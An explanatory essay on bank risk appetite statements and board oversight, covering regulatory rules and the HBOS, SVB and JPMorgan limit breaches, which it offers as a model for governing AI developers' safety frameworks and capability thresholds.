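# Board-approved risk appetite statements in bank regulation as a model for AI safety frameworks

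## What are a risk appetite statement and an AI safety framework?

A risk appetite statement is a document in which a bank's board of directors sets out how much risk, and what kinds, the bank will take to reach its goals. Executives turn it into limits on lending, trading and borrowing, and the board normally reviews it at least once a year. An AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of advanced AI models describes levels of ability at which a model would become dangerous and commits to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches them.

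A risk appetite statement and an AI safety framework are both promises about risk that a firm makes before it knows what keeping them will require. They differ in who can change the promise later. A bank's board has to approve the statement, and a public authority checks that the board is doing its job. AI developers write their own frameworks and have revised them several times, sometimes dropping commitments. One possible remedy is to give the developer's board control of the framework, as in banking, so that executives cannot weaken it on their own.

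### Capacity, appetite, limits and profile

The usual definitions come from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), which the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, wrote for large banks and their supervisors. Four of its terms matter here.

Risk capacity is the most risk a bank can take on, with the resources it has now, before it breaches a constraint. The constraint may be the capital its regulators require, the cash it needs to keep at hand, the competence of its staff and systems, or its obligations to depositors and shareholders. Risk appetite is the total amount and the kinds of risk the bank is willing to take within that capacity. Risk limits are measurable ceilings that share out the appetite among business lines, subsidiaries and types of risk. The risk profile is the risk the bank is actually running at a given moment.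 The four nest like this:

risk profile ≤ risk limits ≤ risk appetite ≤ risk capacity

Suppose a bank could lose £10 billion before falling below its required capital (capacity), and its board will accept a loss of at most £6 billion in a severe recession (appetite). Executives allot £3.5 billion of that to corporate lending, £2 billion to mortgages and £0.5 billion to trading (limits). This month the bank uses its models to estimate that it would lose £3.1 billion, £1.6 billion and £0.2 billion in such a recession, or £4.9 billion in all (profile). If corporate lending then grows until its estimated loss is £3.7 billion, the bank has a limit breach, even though the total of £5.5 billion is still within the appetite. Limits exist so that somebody hears about a problem while there is still room to fix it.

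A risk appetite can fail to protect a bank even when nobody decides to take more risk. Capacity depends on current resources, so if a bank with a capacity of £10 billion and an appetite of £6 billion loses £5 billion elsewhere, its appetite now exceeds its capacity. A bank can also misjudge its total risk when it adds up the risks its teams are taking. If the corporate lenders and the mortgage lenders each assume that the other will have a good year, a single fall in property prices can cause losses for both and push the bank past a total that neither was monitoring.

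The Financial Stability Board wants boards to include more than numbers in a statement. They should also cover risks that are hard to quantify, such as damage to reputation, money laundering and unethical practices, and explain why the bank takes on some risks and avoids others.

### What the board does and what management does

Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer develop the bank's risk appetite, and the board approves it. The three officers also translate it into limits, which the heads of the business lines work within. The chief risk officer leads independent risk management, the unit that measures and challenges risk-taking without reporting to the executives who take the risk. That officer compares the bank's risk profile with its appetite and reports serious breaches to the board. The directors ask what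 management is doing about breaches, question activities outside the statement, and get an independent assessment of whether the arrangement works.

Management has some flexibility in setting limits. It can raise one business line's limit if, say, it lowers another's and the bank as a whole stays within its risk appetite.

So the board's power consists mostly of being informed and being able to refuse, and it can become a formality. The Financial Stability Board observed that at some banks, senior management approved the statement and the board merely "received" or "noted" it. It also observed that boards that approved the statement themselves tended to understand the bank's risk appetite better. Supervisors, the public authorities that examine banks and can order them to change their conduct, should therefore read board minutes and talk to directors to check that the board did not simply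 "rubber stamp" management's proposal.

### Why the idea spread after 2008

After the financial crisis, supervisors found that many boards had no clear idea how much risk their banks were running. Supervisors from ten countries, working as the Senior Supervisors Group, published *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* in 2010. A year earlier, the group had reported that most boards and senior managers did not actively set, measure and keep to an acceptable level of risk. It had found little evidence that boards received definitive information comparing their firms' actual risk with their risk appetite.

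For the 2010 follow-up, the supervisors interviewed directors and executives at fourteen global financial institutions. Most of the firms now had a risk appetite statement, but more than half said theirs had been in force for a year or less. No firm met all of the supervisors' criteria for good practice. Most boards accepted whatever information management chose to provide, and only a few were trying to change what they received.

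In the interviews, firms also described successes. One firm's statement required the board and senior management to understand every risk they took, so the firm had left a profitable business that later caused other firms large losses. Another had halved its holdings of subprime assets before the crisis. Firms gave these accounts to their own supervisors after the event, which makes them somewhat less reliable, but they show how a statement could affect a decision. Firms with less developed frameworks often could not name any decision that their framework had influenced.

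In October 2011, the Financial Stability Board reported that few institutions had yet adopted risk appetite frameworks that they and their supervisors could act on and measure. Its 2013 principles were part of the response.

### HBOS

HBOS, a British bank formed when Halifax and Bank of Scotland merged in 2001, had no risk appetite for the group as a whole until eleven months before it failed. The official account is *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). These regulators took over from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had supervised HBOS.

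HBOS's assets grew from £477 billion at the end of 2004 to £667 billion at the end of 2007, and its wholesale borrowing (from other financial firms and investors rather than depositors) grew from £187 billion to £282 billion. About 75% to 80% of its customer lending was tied to property. On 1 October 2008, close to being unable to pay its debts, HBOS asked the Bank of England for emergency funding. The FCA and PRA calculated that it recognised £52.6 billion of losses on loans and securities from 2008 to 2011.

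The FCA and PRA found that until November 2007 each division of the bank set its own risk appetite, usually in "broad aspirational language" and without measurable targets. The bank rarely assessed the divisions' combined risk. The corporate division lent against commercial property while the retail division lent to landlords, and nobody had a way to consider how both sets of loans might go bad at the same time. When an internal credit committee asked in May 2006 for the group's property exposure across all divisions, several businesses could not supply it. The bank planned its growth first and derived its risk appetite from the plan. An executive paper of January 2007 described the bank's account of its own risk appetite as a "by-product of the business planning process".

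The board approved its first group-wide statement that November, after the FSA recommended such statements to the whole industry. The minutes reproduce extracts from the paper, but the FCA and PRA found no evidence of a substantive discussion. Management planned to have the statement in routine use by the first half of 2009, but the bank failed before then.

HBOS's lack of a group-wide risk appetite statement does not by itself explain its collapse. The FCA and PRA acknowledge that having a group-wide risk appetite was not common practice among UK banks in the 2000s. They also list other causes, including a culture that put growth first and a supervisor that trusted management too much. Only one of the twelve non-executive directors had a background in banking, and he joined in May 2007.

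HBOS regularly raised the limits it did have, which is more telling for AI frameworks. Its corporate division had ceilings on lending to each industry, and the bank typically raised a ceiling when lending reached or breached it. During the crisis, it also raised its limit on funding due within a month, from £50 billion to £75 billion by August 2008. The usual argument was that market conditions made the increase necessary. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that the board challenged the regular raising of limits.

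Another bank, one of those the Senior Supervisors Group visited, breached its limit on value-at-risk at the height of the crisis. Value-at-risk is an estimate of how much a firm could lose on its positions in all but the rarest bad days. The business asked the board for a higher limit. The board's risk committee refused, and its chair then spoke to the chief risk officer every week until the exposure was back under the old limit. Both banks had a written limit, but at this one the people who wanted to raise it needed someone else's approval.

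### A capability threshold and its safeguards

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks. AI developers began publishing them in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by March 2025.

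The core of most frameworks is the capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. For example, the version of Anthropic's policy that METR reviewed includes CBRN-3, a threshold named after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy such a weapon. Anthropic judges this by comparing what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but start without specialist expertise.

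The developer then tests the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. If the results put a model at or near a threshold, the developer has to strengthen security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who has them can run it without the developer's controls. It also has to strengthen the measures on the released product that stop users from using the dangerous ability. If these protections are not ready, the developer is supposed to wait. METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in seven.

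A capability threshold therefore differs somewhat from a risk limit. A bank commits a breach as soon as it exceeds a limit, whereas a developer whose model passes a threshold breaks its promise only if it carries on without the safeguards. There is also no overall level of risk that the thresholds add up to. Anthropic describes its safeguards as bringing risk down to acceptable levels, but METR points out that there is no consensus on what level is acceptable.

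Of the nine elements that METR looked for, only one was present in all twelve frameworks: a provision for updating the framework.

### Who changes the document

Developers have good reasons to want that provision, since tests improve and a threshold written in 2023 may turn out to be set at the wrong level. Banks face the same difficulty. The Senior Supervisors Group wanted risk appetite to be flexible, and asked only that firms decide deliberately on any move away from their original strategy and document the decision. It also warned that a framework stops being useful if a firm's goals are "constantly adapted to justify every emerging opportunity".

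A very small edit to an AI framework might be enough to let a model fall below a threshold. Suppose a developer stopped comparing its model with the online resources of 2023 and compared it instead with what other companies' models can already do. It would then be measuring marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. As rival models improved, a model that had once been over the threshold could drop below it without any change in its abilities. There may be a respectable case for measuring risk that way. But if the executives who want to release the model can also make the edit, the threshold binds them only to the extent that the edit would have consequences they want to avoid, such as embarrassment or the anger of their staff.

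Would it help to give the document to the board? That depends on which of three kinds of change one is worried about.

Management may change the framework without approval from the board or anyone outside management. Board ownership is meant to prevent this kind of change, called a unilateral management revision. To prevent it, the board would have to control more than the framework's text. The ceilings at HBOS were working limits set below any statement of appetite, and executives at an AI developer could similarly leave a threshold unchanged while making the test for it easier to pass.

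Board ownership does not prevent management and the board from changing the framework together. It adds a meeting, a record and the possibility of a refusal, and how much these help depends on the directors. The risk committee that held the value-at-risk limit used its power to refuse. The HBOS board, by contrast, approved a group-wide statement with no recorded debate, and the FCA and PRA hold that board ultimately responsible for the bank's failure.

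Management, with or without the board, may also press ahead over an outside authority's objection. Outside oversight is a barrier only if someone outside the firm has the power to object and is willing to use it. Banks have supervisors, and the Financial Stability Board expects boards to discuss material changes in risk appetite with them. Supervision can still fail. The FSA had identified HBOS's dependence on wholesale funding and the risks in its commercial property lending years before the collapse, but according to the FCA and PRA, it did not do enough about them in time. Having the board approve an AI developer's framework adds a second approval inside the company, but no outside supervisor.

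## What must a bank's board approve, and what may management change alone?

At a large US bank, the board must approve the risk appetite statement at least once a year, along with any significant change to the bank's wider arrangements for managing risk. Executives can usually divide the total risk allowed among business lines, and later reallocate it, without board approval. They can often also change the models that estimate the bank's risk, and a new model that gives lower estimates can let the bank take more risk under the same limits.

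The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, sets the rules in its "heightened standards" (appendix D to part 30 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations). They apply to banks with average assets of at least $50 billion, a threshold the OCC (2025) has proposed raising to $700 billion. The OCC (2014) adopted the standards as guidelines, so they use "should" rather than "must", but the OCC can take action against a bank that falls short of them.

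The board here is the bank's own, even when the bank belongs to a larger group. A bank may adopt its parent company's framework unchanged only if the two face substantially the same risks. The OCC considers this true if the bank holds at least 95% of the parent's assets, and a bank below that threshold can try to persuade the OCC with a written analysis. Any other bank should have its own framework, so that decisions by the parent's directors and managers do not endanger the bank.

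### What the statement has to contain

The risk appetite statement is the basis of a larger written document, the risk governance framework. Independent risk management designs the framework, and the board or its risk committee (a smaller group of directors) approves it. The framework records which decisions the board has delegated to executives.

Under paragraph II.E of the standards, the statement has a written part and a set of numerical limits. In the written part, the bank should describe a safe and sound risk culture and explain how it will assess and accept risks, including those that are hard to quantify. The limits cover earnings, capital and liquidity, which is the bank's ability to pay what it owes on time. Where appropriate, the bank should draw on stress tests, which estimate its losses in a hypothetical crisis such as a deep recession.

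The OCC wants the limits low enough that management and the board start reducing risk before the bank's earnings, liquidity or capital are in danger. If losing $2 billion would put a bank below its required capital, a loss limit of $1.9 billion is of little use. By the time anyone reported a breach, it might be too late to sell assets or raise money.

Where possible, the bank should choose measures of total risk that it can divide into limits for individual units. Stress losses can be divided fairly well, since a bank can add its estimated trading losses to its estimated lending losses. The risk of a long computer failure is harder to divide, and for such risks the OCC accepts limits that reasonably reflect the total risk the board and executives are willing to bear.

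The Financial Stability Board also recommends that a bank record the main assumptions behind its business plans at the time the board approves them, so that directors can check those assumptions later. Suppose a board accepted a high limit on mortgage lending because it expected house prices to keep rising. If prices fall, the directors can reconsider the limit without having to show that anyone broke a rule.

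The OCC expects the framework to cover seven kinds of risk: credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, operational, compliance and strategic. The list, in appendix D, also included reputation risk until 2026, when the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, barred themselves from criticising a bank over harm to its public image that has no clear and direct connection with its financial or operational condition. Their notice in the Federal Register of 10 April 2026 deleted reputation risk from the list and changed nothing else in appendix D.

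The ban applies only to regulators. A bank can still cover reputation in its statement, as the Financial Stability Board recommends, but its board now chooses whether to do so. The amendment shows that an outside authority that writes the list of risks a board must consider can also shorten it, which matters for AI frameworks too.

### Who sets the limits underneath

The OCC divides the writing of limits below the risk appetite statement between two groups. Independent risk management sets concentration limits, which cap how much the bank can have at stake in, for example, one industry or with one borrower. Front line units are the parts of the bank that bring in revenue, cut costs, or run operations or technology for the rest. They set their own limits in their own written policies, so a trading desk can draft the limits on its own trading.

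Paragraph II.F constrains the desk by requiring that all these limits, added together, keep the bank within the limits in its statement. Independent risk management should also tell the chief executive and the board about significant cases in which it judges a risk differently from the front line unit. If it disagrees with the chief executive, it should tell the board.

The OCC gives some protection to the officer who has to deliver that message, the head of independent risk management. This officer has unrestricted access to the directors, and the board or its risk committee approves the officer's appointment, removal and pay. Without these rules, a chief executive who wanted higher limits could look for a more agreeable risk officer.

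Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, the chief risk officer approves the limits for each business line together with the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Moving room under these limits from one business line to another requires approval by "senior management and the board as appropriate". This wording doesn't specify when the board must approve a transfer, so each bank has to decide that in its own delegations of authority. A board can choose to vote on every transfer.

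The Financial Stability Board says a bank can consider market benchmarks when setting a limit, but should not base its limits strictly on comparison with its peers or simply adopt the regulatory maximum. If banks copied each other, one bank's higher limit would give others a reason to raise theirs, even though none of them could bear a larger loss than before. An AI developer would have much the same problem if it looked only at marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to that from models already available.

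### What has to come back to the board

Under paragraph II.G, the board or its risk committee reviews and approves the risk appetite statement at least annually, and sooner if there is a material change in the bank's business, strategy or risk profile, or in market conditions. At least once a quarter, independent risk management compares the bank's risk profile with its risk appetite, checks the concentration limits, and reports to the board or the committee. Front line units also check their own limits at least quarterly, but they report to independent risk management, so directors may never hear about a small breach on one trading desk.

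Paragraph II.H deals with breaches. The bank should have procedures to:

- identify breaches of the statement, the concentration limits and the front line limits
- grade them by how badly they affect the bank
- decide when and how to inform the board, the managers concerned, independent risk management, internal audit and the OCC
- describe in writing how the bank has resolved the breach or will resolve it
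- hold people accountable, with consequences that depend on how large, frequent and repeated the breaches are

The OCC is among those to be informed of a breach, but the bank writes the protocol and rates the breach's severity. If the bank rates a breach too leniently, the OCC may not learn of it until its examiners find it. The paragraph also does not rule out resolving a breach by raising the limit, as HBOS habitually did with its ceilings on lending to each industry. A US bank that did this would still have to keep the sum of its limits within the risk appetite statement, and repeated breaches should have consequences. The OCC expects banks to consider the statement and limits when they set pay, approve new products and decide on acquisitions.

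Under paragraph III.A, the board or its risk committee should approve "any significant changes" to the risk governance framework. The OCC does not define "significant", so someone inside the bank has to decide whether a change is big enough to bring to the directors, and that person will often be the one who wants to make it. As a partial check, internal auditors or an outside party should assess at least once a year how well the framework is designed and whether it works.

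Under paragraph III.B, the directors can also use reports from independent risk management and internal audit to question, challenge and, when necessary, oppose decisions that could push the bank's risk profile above its risk appetite. At least two directors must be independent of the bank and its parent, and all directors should receive training on the bank's complex products and main risks.

The Financial Stability Board's (FSB) principles divide the work in a similar way, but put more emphasis on whether directors understand what they have approved. The FSB observes that boards which approve the statement understand it better than boards which only "note" it, though this may be because engaged boards are more likely to insist on a vote. Under the principles, supervisors should read minutes for signs of rubber-stamping and also look for evidence that the board understands how management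 interprets and applies the limits. For example, a director who approves a $1 billion limit cannot tell how much risk it allows without knowing what the bank counts towards it.

Under the principles, supervisors should also regularly discuss with the bank changes to the framework, limit breaches and significant departures from the statement. The principles don't require the supervisor's approval, so the bank can go ahead after the discussion unless the supervisor uses some other power to stop it.

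### Australia, the Federal Reserve and the EU

*Prudential Standard CPS 220 Risk Management* (2019), issued by the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), requires a bank's board to set the risk appetite and approve the statement. The bank must send APRA a copy within 10 business days of the board's approval, both when it first adopts the statement and after any material revision. APRA therefore learns of a weaker statement quickly, but only after the board has adopted it. The OCC's standards have no equivalent requirement for revised statements.

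The same 10 business days apply when an Australian bank becomes aware of a significant breach of its risk management framework, or discovers that the framework did not adequately address a material risk. The second duty is unusual, and it is useful because a bank can stay within all its limits and still be in trouble if it has no limit on the thing that is going wrong.

APRA also requires the chair of the board and the chair of its risk committee to sign a declaration each year that, to the best of the board's knowledge, the bank's systems for managing risk are appropriate and working. If there has been a significant breach, the board must qualify the declaration and explain what happened. At least every three years, people independent of the bank's operations must review the whole framework, including whether it is still consistent with the board's risk appetite.

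In the US, the Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks, and its Regulation YY is narrower. Under the rules it adopted in 2014, the board of a large holding company approves at least annually how much liquidity risk the company may take, rather than a statement covering all its risks. A risk committee of the board approves the company's risk-management policies.

The EU's 2013 Capital Requirements Directive is more general. It requires a bank's management body, the EU term for its board, to approve and periodically review the bank's strategies and policies for taking and managing risk. At significant banks, a committee of non-executive members advises on risk appetite, but the full body remains responsible for it.

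### A $1 billion example

Suppose a bank's board approves a statement capping the bank's losses in a severe recession at $1 billion and lets executives divide the total. They allot $400 million to trading, $450 million to lending and $150 million to treasury, the department that manages the bank's own cash and funding.

The head of trading then asks for another $100 million. Lending is not using all of its limit, so the executives lower that limit to $350 million and raise trading's to $500 million. The total is still $1 billion, so the board does not have to vote. The executives are still constrained in practice, because if lending's estimated losses were already $420 million, cutting its limit to $350 million would immediately put it in breach.

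A few months later, the head of trading asks for $100 million more. This time no other department has anything to spare. Granting the request would bring the total to $1.1 billion, above the figure in the statement, so the executives have to ask the board, which can refuse.

A board that finds this too permissive can add a maximum for each type of risk. The Financial Stability Board recommends such maximums and APRA requires them. If the board had capped trading losses at $450 million in the statement, executives could have moved only $50 million from lending without its approval.

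Suppose the board has refused the extra $100 million, and trading's estimated losses have reached its $500 million limit. The bank's analysts then introduce a new model, which estimates that the same positions, on the same day, would lose $380 million in the same recession. Trading now has room for another $120 million of estimated losses, though no limit has changed and the bank's rules don't require anyone to ask the board.

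How much extra risk is that? If losses grow in proportion to positions, the desk can expand until its estimated losses are back at $500 million, which means multiplying its positions by 500/380, or about 1.32. Under the old model, the larger positions would lose

$500 million × 500/380 ≈ $658 million.

If lending and treasury are also at their limits, the bank's total under the old model is $1.158 billion, more than the $1.1 billion the board turned down.

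| Stress losses, $ million | Trading | Lending | Treasury | Total | Does the board have to vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First allocation | 400 | 450 | 150 | 1,000 | Yes, on the total |
| Executives move $100 million | 500 | 350 | 150 | 1,000 | No |
| Trading asks for $100 million more | 600 | 350 | 150 | 1,100 | Yes |
| Trading fills its limit under the new model (losses shown under the old model) | 658 | 350 | 150 | 1,158 | No, unless the bank's rules cover models |

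A new model that multiplies every estimated loss by some fraction *r* has the same effect as keeping the old model and dividing the limit by *r*. Here *r* is 0.76, so adopting the new model has the same effect as raising a $500 million limit to $658 million.

The new model may well be better. If the old model overstated losses, the desk was never running $500 million of risk, and the directors might be glad to let it expand. But they chose $1 billion with the old model's estimates in mind, and somebody else has since changed how losses are measured. The timing of such a change may also be suspicious. If trading's limit had still been $400 million when its estimated losses reached $500 million, the desk would have been $100 million over, and the new model would have ended the breach without the desk selling anything.

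### Who approves the model?

The Financial Stability Board's 2013 principles expressly exclude "the models and systems to measure and aggregate risks" from the framework that a board approves. They also exclude the processes for setting strategy and developing the business plan, and refer readers to separate guidance on all these subjects. The principles make the chief risk officer responsible for the integrity of the bank's measurement techniques, and internal audit responsible for assessing whether those techniques are well designed and effective. But a board could follow the principles fully and approve every change to the risk appetite statement without ever voting on the model that determines what the statement's numbers mean.

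The OCC's standards are less clear on this point. They define a bank's risk profile as an assessment that uses "methodologies consistent with the risk appetite statement". Independent risk management should also have policies on how the bank measures its total risks, and these policies are part of the bank's risk governance arrangements. A board could therefore argue that replacing the trading model is a significant change that needs its approval. But the OCC does not list model changes among the things a board must approve, and an executive could argue just as plausibly that a better estimate is routine maintenance. The board could settle the matter in advance by naming the measurement method in the risk appetite statement.

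In Australia, the framework covers models. A bank's policies must include a process for validating, approving and using any model that measures risk. The board must ensure that it recognises the uncertainties, limitations and assumptions in how the bank measures each material risk, but APRA does not require it to approve each model. The EU goes further for one group of models. Under its Capital Requirements Regulation, also of 2013, a bank that uses its own credit-risk models to calculate its required capital needs its supervisor's permission before materially changing them.

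US regulators have separate guidance on models. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. The new guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

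The guidance centres on validation, an assessment of whether a model performs as expected and where it becomes unreliable. For the new trading model in the example, validators would examine its assumptions and data, compare its predictions with what happened, and might also compare it with other models. They would generally finish before the bank first used the model, and the bank would keep monitoring its performance afterwards. The agencies also look for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

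This would help if the $380 million estimate were simply wrong. A validator might find, for example, that the analysts had fitted the model to a few unusually calm years. But a bank may use a model before validation is complete in circumstances such as "an urgent business need", and a trading desk that has just reached its limit will probably think it has one. The bank should then pay closer attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider controls such as restricting the model's use.

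Validators assess whether $380 million is a sound estimate, not whether the bank should use the $120 million of room that the estimate creates. The guidance also gives the board no role in approving models. A bank could close this gap with its own rule: when a model changes, the bank restates the limit in the new model's terms, so that $500 million becomes $380 million, and the board decides whether to raise it again. Running both models side by side for a few months would give the directors better evidence for that decision.

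The guidance is not binding either. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

The guidance also does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because the agencies considered both too new and fast-changing. The OCC wrote in an accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

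On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing how banks use AI, announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's current term for artificial intelligence in general. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework supplements existing model risk management practices and does not set supervisory expectations for banks. Banks also should not have to define a separate risk appetite for AI. If the trading desk's new model were a generative AI system, the bank would therefore largely decide for itself what checks to make before lowering its loss estimate from $500 million to $380 million.

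## Did board-approved limits hold when banks got into trouble?

In three well-documented cases, the limits did not hold. Silicon Valley Bank, JPMorgan and Credit Suisse each exceeded their own risk limits for weeks, months or years before losing billions of dollars, and people inside all three banks knew it. The banks had plenty of warning from the limits but failed to act on it when that meant selling assets, demanding more collateral or upsetting a good client.

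A bank that has exceeded a limit can cut the risk to get back under it. It can also raise the limit, tolerate the breach, or change the measurement so that the same positions produce a smaller number. HBOS habitually raised its limits. Silicon Valley Bank tolerated breaches for years and then changed the measurement. JPMorgan and Credit Suisse raised limits, tolerated breaches, and changed measurements.

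At Silicon Valley Bank, the board's risk appetite statement omitted the most important limit. At Credit Suisse, the most important limits were those for individual clients, which the risk department set. These cases therefore mainly test the limits beneath a board's statement.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits from technology companies and the funds that invest in them, and put much of the money into long-term government bonds and mortgage-backed securities. Its securities holdings grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). By the end of 2022, over 94% of the money on deposit was above the deposit insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

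Existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. US rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. Management expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, but regulators closed the bank first.

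SVB measured its exposure to interest rates in two ways. The first was how net interest income, which is what a bank earns on its loans and securities minus what it pays for its funding, might change over the next year. The second was economic value of equity (EVE), which is the present value of everything the bank expects to receive minus the present value of everything it expects to pay. A bank with a lot of long-term bonds can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, because a bond pays the same interest next year even if its market price has dropped by a fifth.

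In April 2023, the Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, reviewed the bank's failure. One chapter of that review, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, reports that SVB's board-approved risk appetite statement included only net interest income and tested it against only one event, a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point over twelve months. SVB's models predicted that its income would go up when rates rose. The board's limit therefore guarded against falling rates rather than the rising rates that brought the bank down.

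The EVE limits were in a separate treasury policy. The FDIC, as receiver of the failed bank, gave the figures in a court filing described in the banking newsletter bankregblog (*FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*). If rates moved by one percentage point, the inner limit on the change in EVE was 8% and the outer limit was 10%. For a two-point move, the limits were 16% and 20%.

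SVB exceeded its long-term interest-rate limits on and off from 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review. One of the bank's charts shows it over both the inner and the outer limit for most of the time between September 2020 and October 2022. Management reported the breaches to the board's risk committee, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that anyone told the full board.

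Weaknesses in SVB's interest-rate policy and executive pay may help explain why this went on for so long. The FDIC alleges that the policy required the treasurer to propose a plan for getting back under the limits, and committees to review and approve it. But the Federal Reserve found that the policy did not specify how staff should report long-lasting breaches. It also did not explain how the limits were chosen, and there was no sign that anyone had justified their level since at least 2018. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes how SVB based executives' bonuses on return on equity and shareholder returns, with little or no link to risk management. The directors on the pay committee knew that risk management was weak, but decided against cutting bonuses for fear that executives would leave.

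### How a deposit assumption ended a breach

In April 2022, SVB changed how its EVE model treated deposits instead of changing its bond holdings. Most depositors can leave whenever they like, so to value deposits, a bank has to assume how long they will stay. If it assumes they will stay for many years at low interest, the deposits resemble cheap long-term borrowing, which becomes more valuable to the bank as rates rise. In the model, that gain offsets the loss on the bank's bonds.

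The size of the offset depends on duration, which is roughly the percentage by which something loses value when rates rise by one percentage point. For a rise of one point,

loss of EVE ≈ 1% × (asset duration × assets − deposit duration × deposits).

A hypothetical bank has $200 billion of assets and $180 billion of deposits, so its economic value of equity (EVE) is $20 billion. Its assets have a duration of 4 years, and it assumes its deposits have a duration of 3. If rates rise by one percentage point, the assets lose $8 billion and the value of the deposits falls by $5.4 billion. EVE drops by $2.6 billion, or 13%, which would exceed SVB's outer limit.

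Now suppose the bank decides that its depositors are more loyal than it thought, and raises its estimate of the duration of deposits to 4. The value of what it owes falls by $7.2 billion instead, and EVE drops by only $0.8 billion, or 4%. The bank is well within the limit, although its bonds and customers haven't changed.

According to the FDIC, as bankregblog relays it, SVB raised how long it assumed deposits would stay from 5.5 to 12 years. The board's risk committee had received a report in January 2022 that proposed "managing EVE sensitivity through deposit modeling". The chief financial officer insisted on the change, and nobody on that committee or the executives' asset and liability committee objected.

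These are the FDIC's allegations in a lawsuit, but the Federal Reserve independently called the change poorly supported. Many of the deposits were new, SVB had little historical data on them, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates are rising fast. The new assumption brought measured risk within the limits, but SVB was over them again by the autumn. It had started removing its hedges, contracts that protected it against rising rates, in March 2022 and removed the rest in July.

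Management did something similar with liquidity. A stress test as of 31 August 2022 showed that SVB would be about $18 billion short of cash over 30 days, and a federal rule required it to hold enough to cover the needs projected by such a test. Management began arranging more borrowing, and in October it also changed its assumptions about undrawn loans and payments within the day, which reduced the cash the bank appeared to need by about $8 billion and $5 billion respectively. The Federal Reserve could not establish management's intent but noted that the changes came while the shortfalls were severe.

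Examiners found that SVB had breached its EVE limits in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but they raised their concerns about interest-rate risk as advice or verbal comments rather than formal findings. In January 2022, SVB told supervisors that it might assume a longer duration for its deposits. Supervisors put off a full examination of its interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023, and the bank failed before then.

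SVB also stopped giving investors its EVE figures. Bloomberg Law reported that the bank had published them for a decade, then left them out of its last annual report without explanation, two weeks before it failed.

A court ruling of 28 August 2026 gives some reason to doubt that it would have helped if the full board had known. Stempel (2026), in *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*, reports that Judge Beth Labson Freeman, after a 12-day trial, rejected an attempt to recover that sum from the FDIC by the trust that took over the claims of SVB's parent company. She found that the chief financial officer, the treasurer and others had negligently taken excessive interest-rate and liquidity risks, with the board's encouragement. Directors who encouraged the strategy might well have approved a higher limit if asked.

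The EVE limit seems to have been set at a reasonable level. Octus describes an analysis of damages in the case, which assumed that a bank respecting its limits would not have bought an extra $32.7 billion of long-term securities in the first three quarters of 2021. That is about a quarter of all the securities SVB held that year. If management had treated the limit as binding, SVB would have entered 2022 with a much smaller problem.

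### The London Whale

JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, had built up the positions in London. They were so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations conducted the main public inquiry and published its findings in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

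One way the unit got around its limits was through a new value-at-risk model. When JPMorgan introduced it, the unit's measured risk fell by 50% overnight, which had the same effect as doubling the limit. Some of these details come from Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, an investment site's summary of the Senate report.

By February 2012, the unit's exposure on another set of measures had reached about 270% of what the bank allowed. Ina Drew, who ran the Chief Investment Office, agreed that month to increase the limit, writing that she had "no memory of this limit" and calling it "old and outdated". The unit was still over its limit on 17 April, when an internal notice listed a breach of 1,074% that had lasted 71 days.

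Drew was in charge of the traders who had exceeded the limit, and by her own account she had forgotten that it existed. She may still have been right that it was out of date. SVB also seems to have let its limits go out of date, and an old limit can be either too loose or too tight. An annual review is a better time to find out that a limit needs replacing, when nobody is yet in breach and the new figure doesn't have to accommodate positions that traders already hold.

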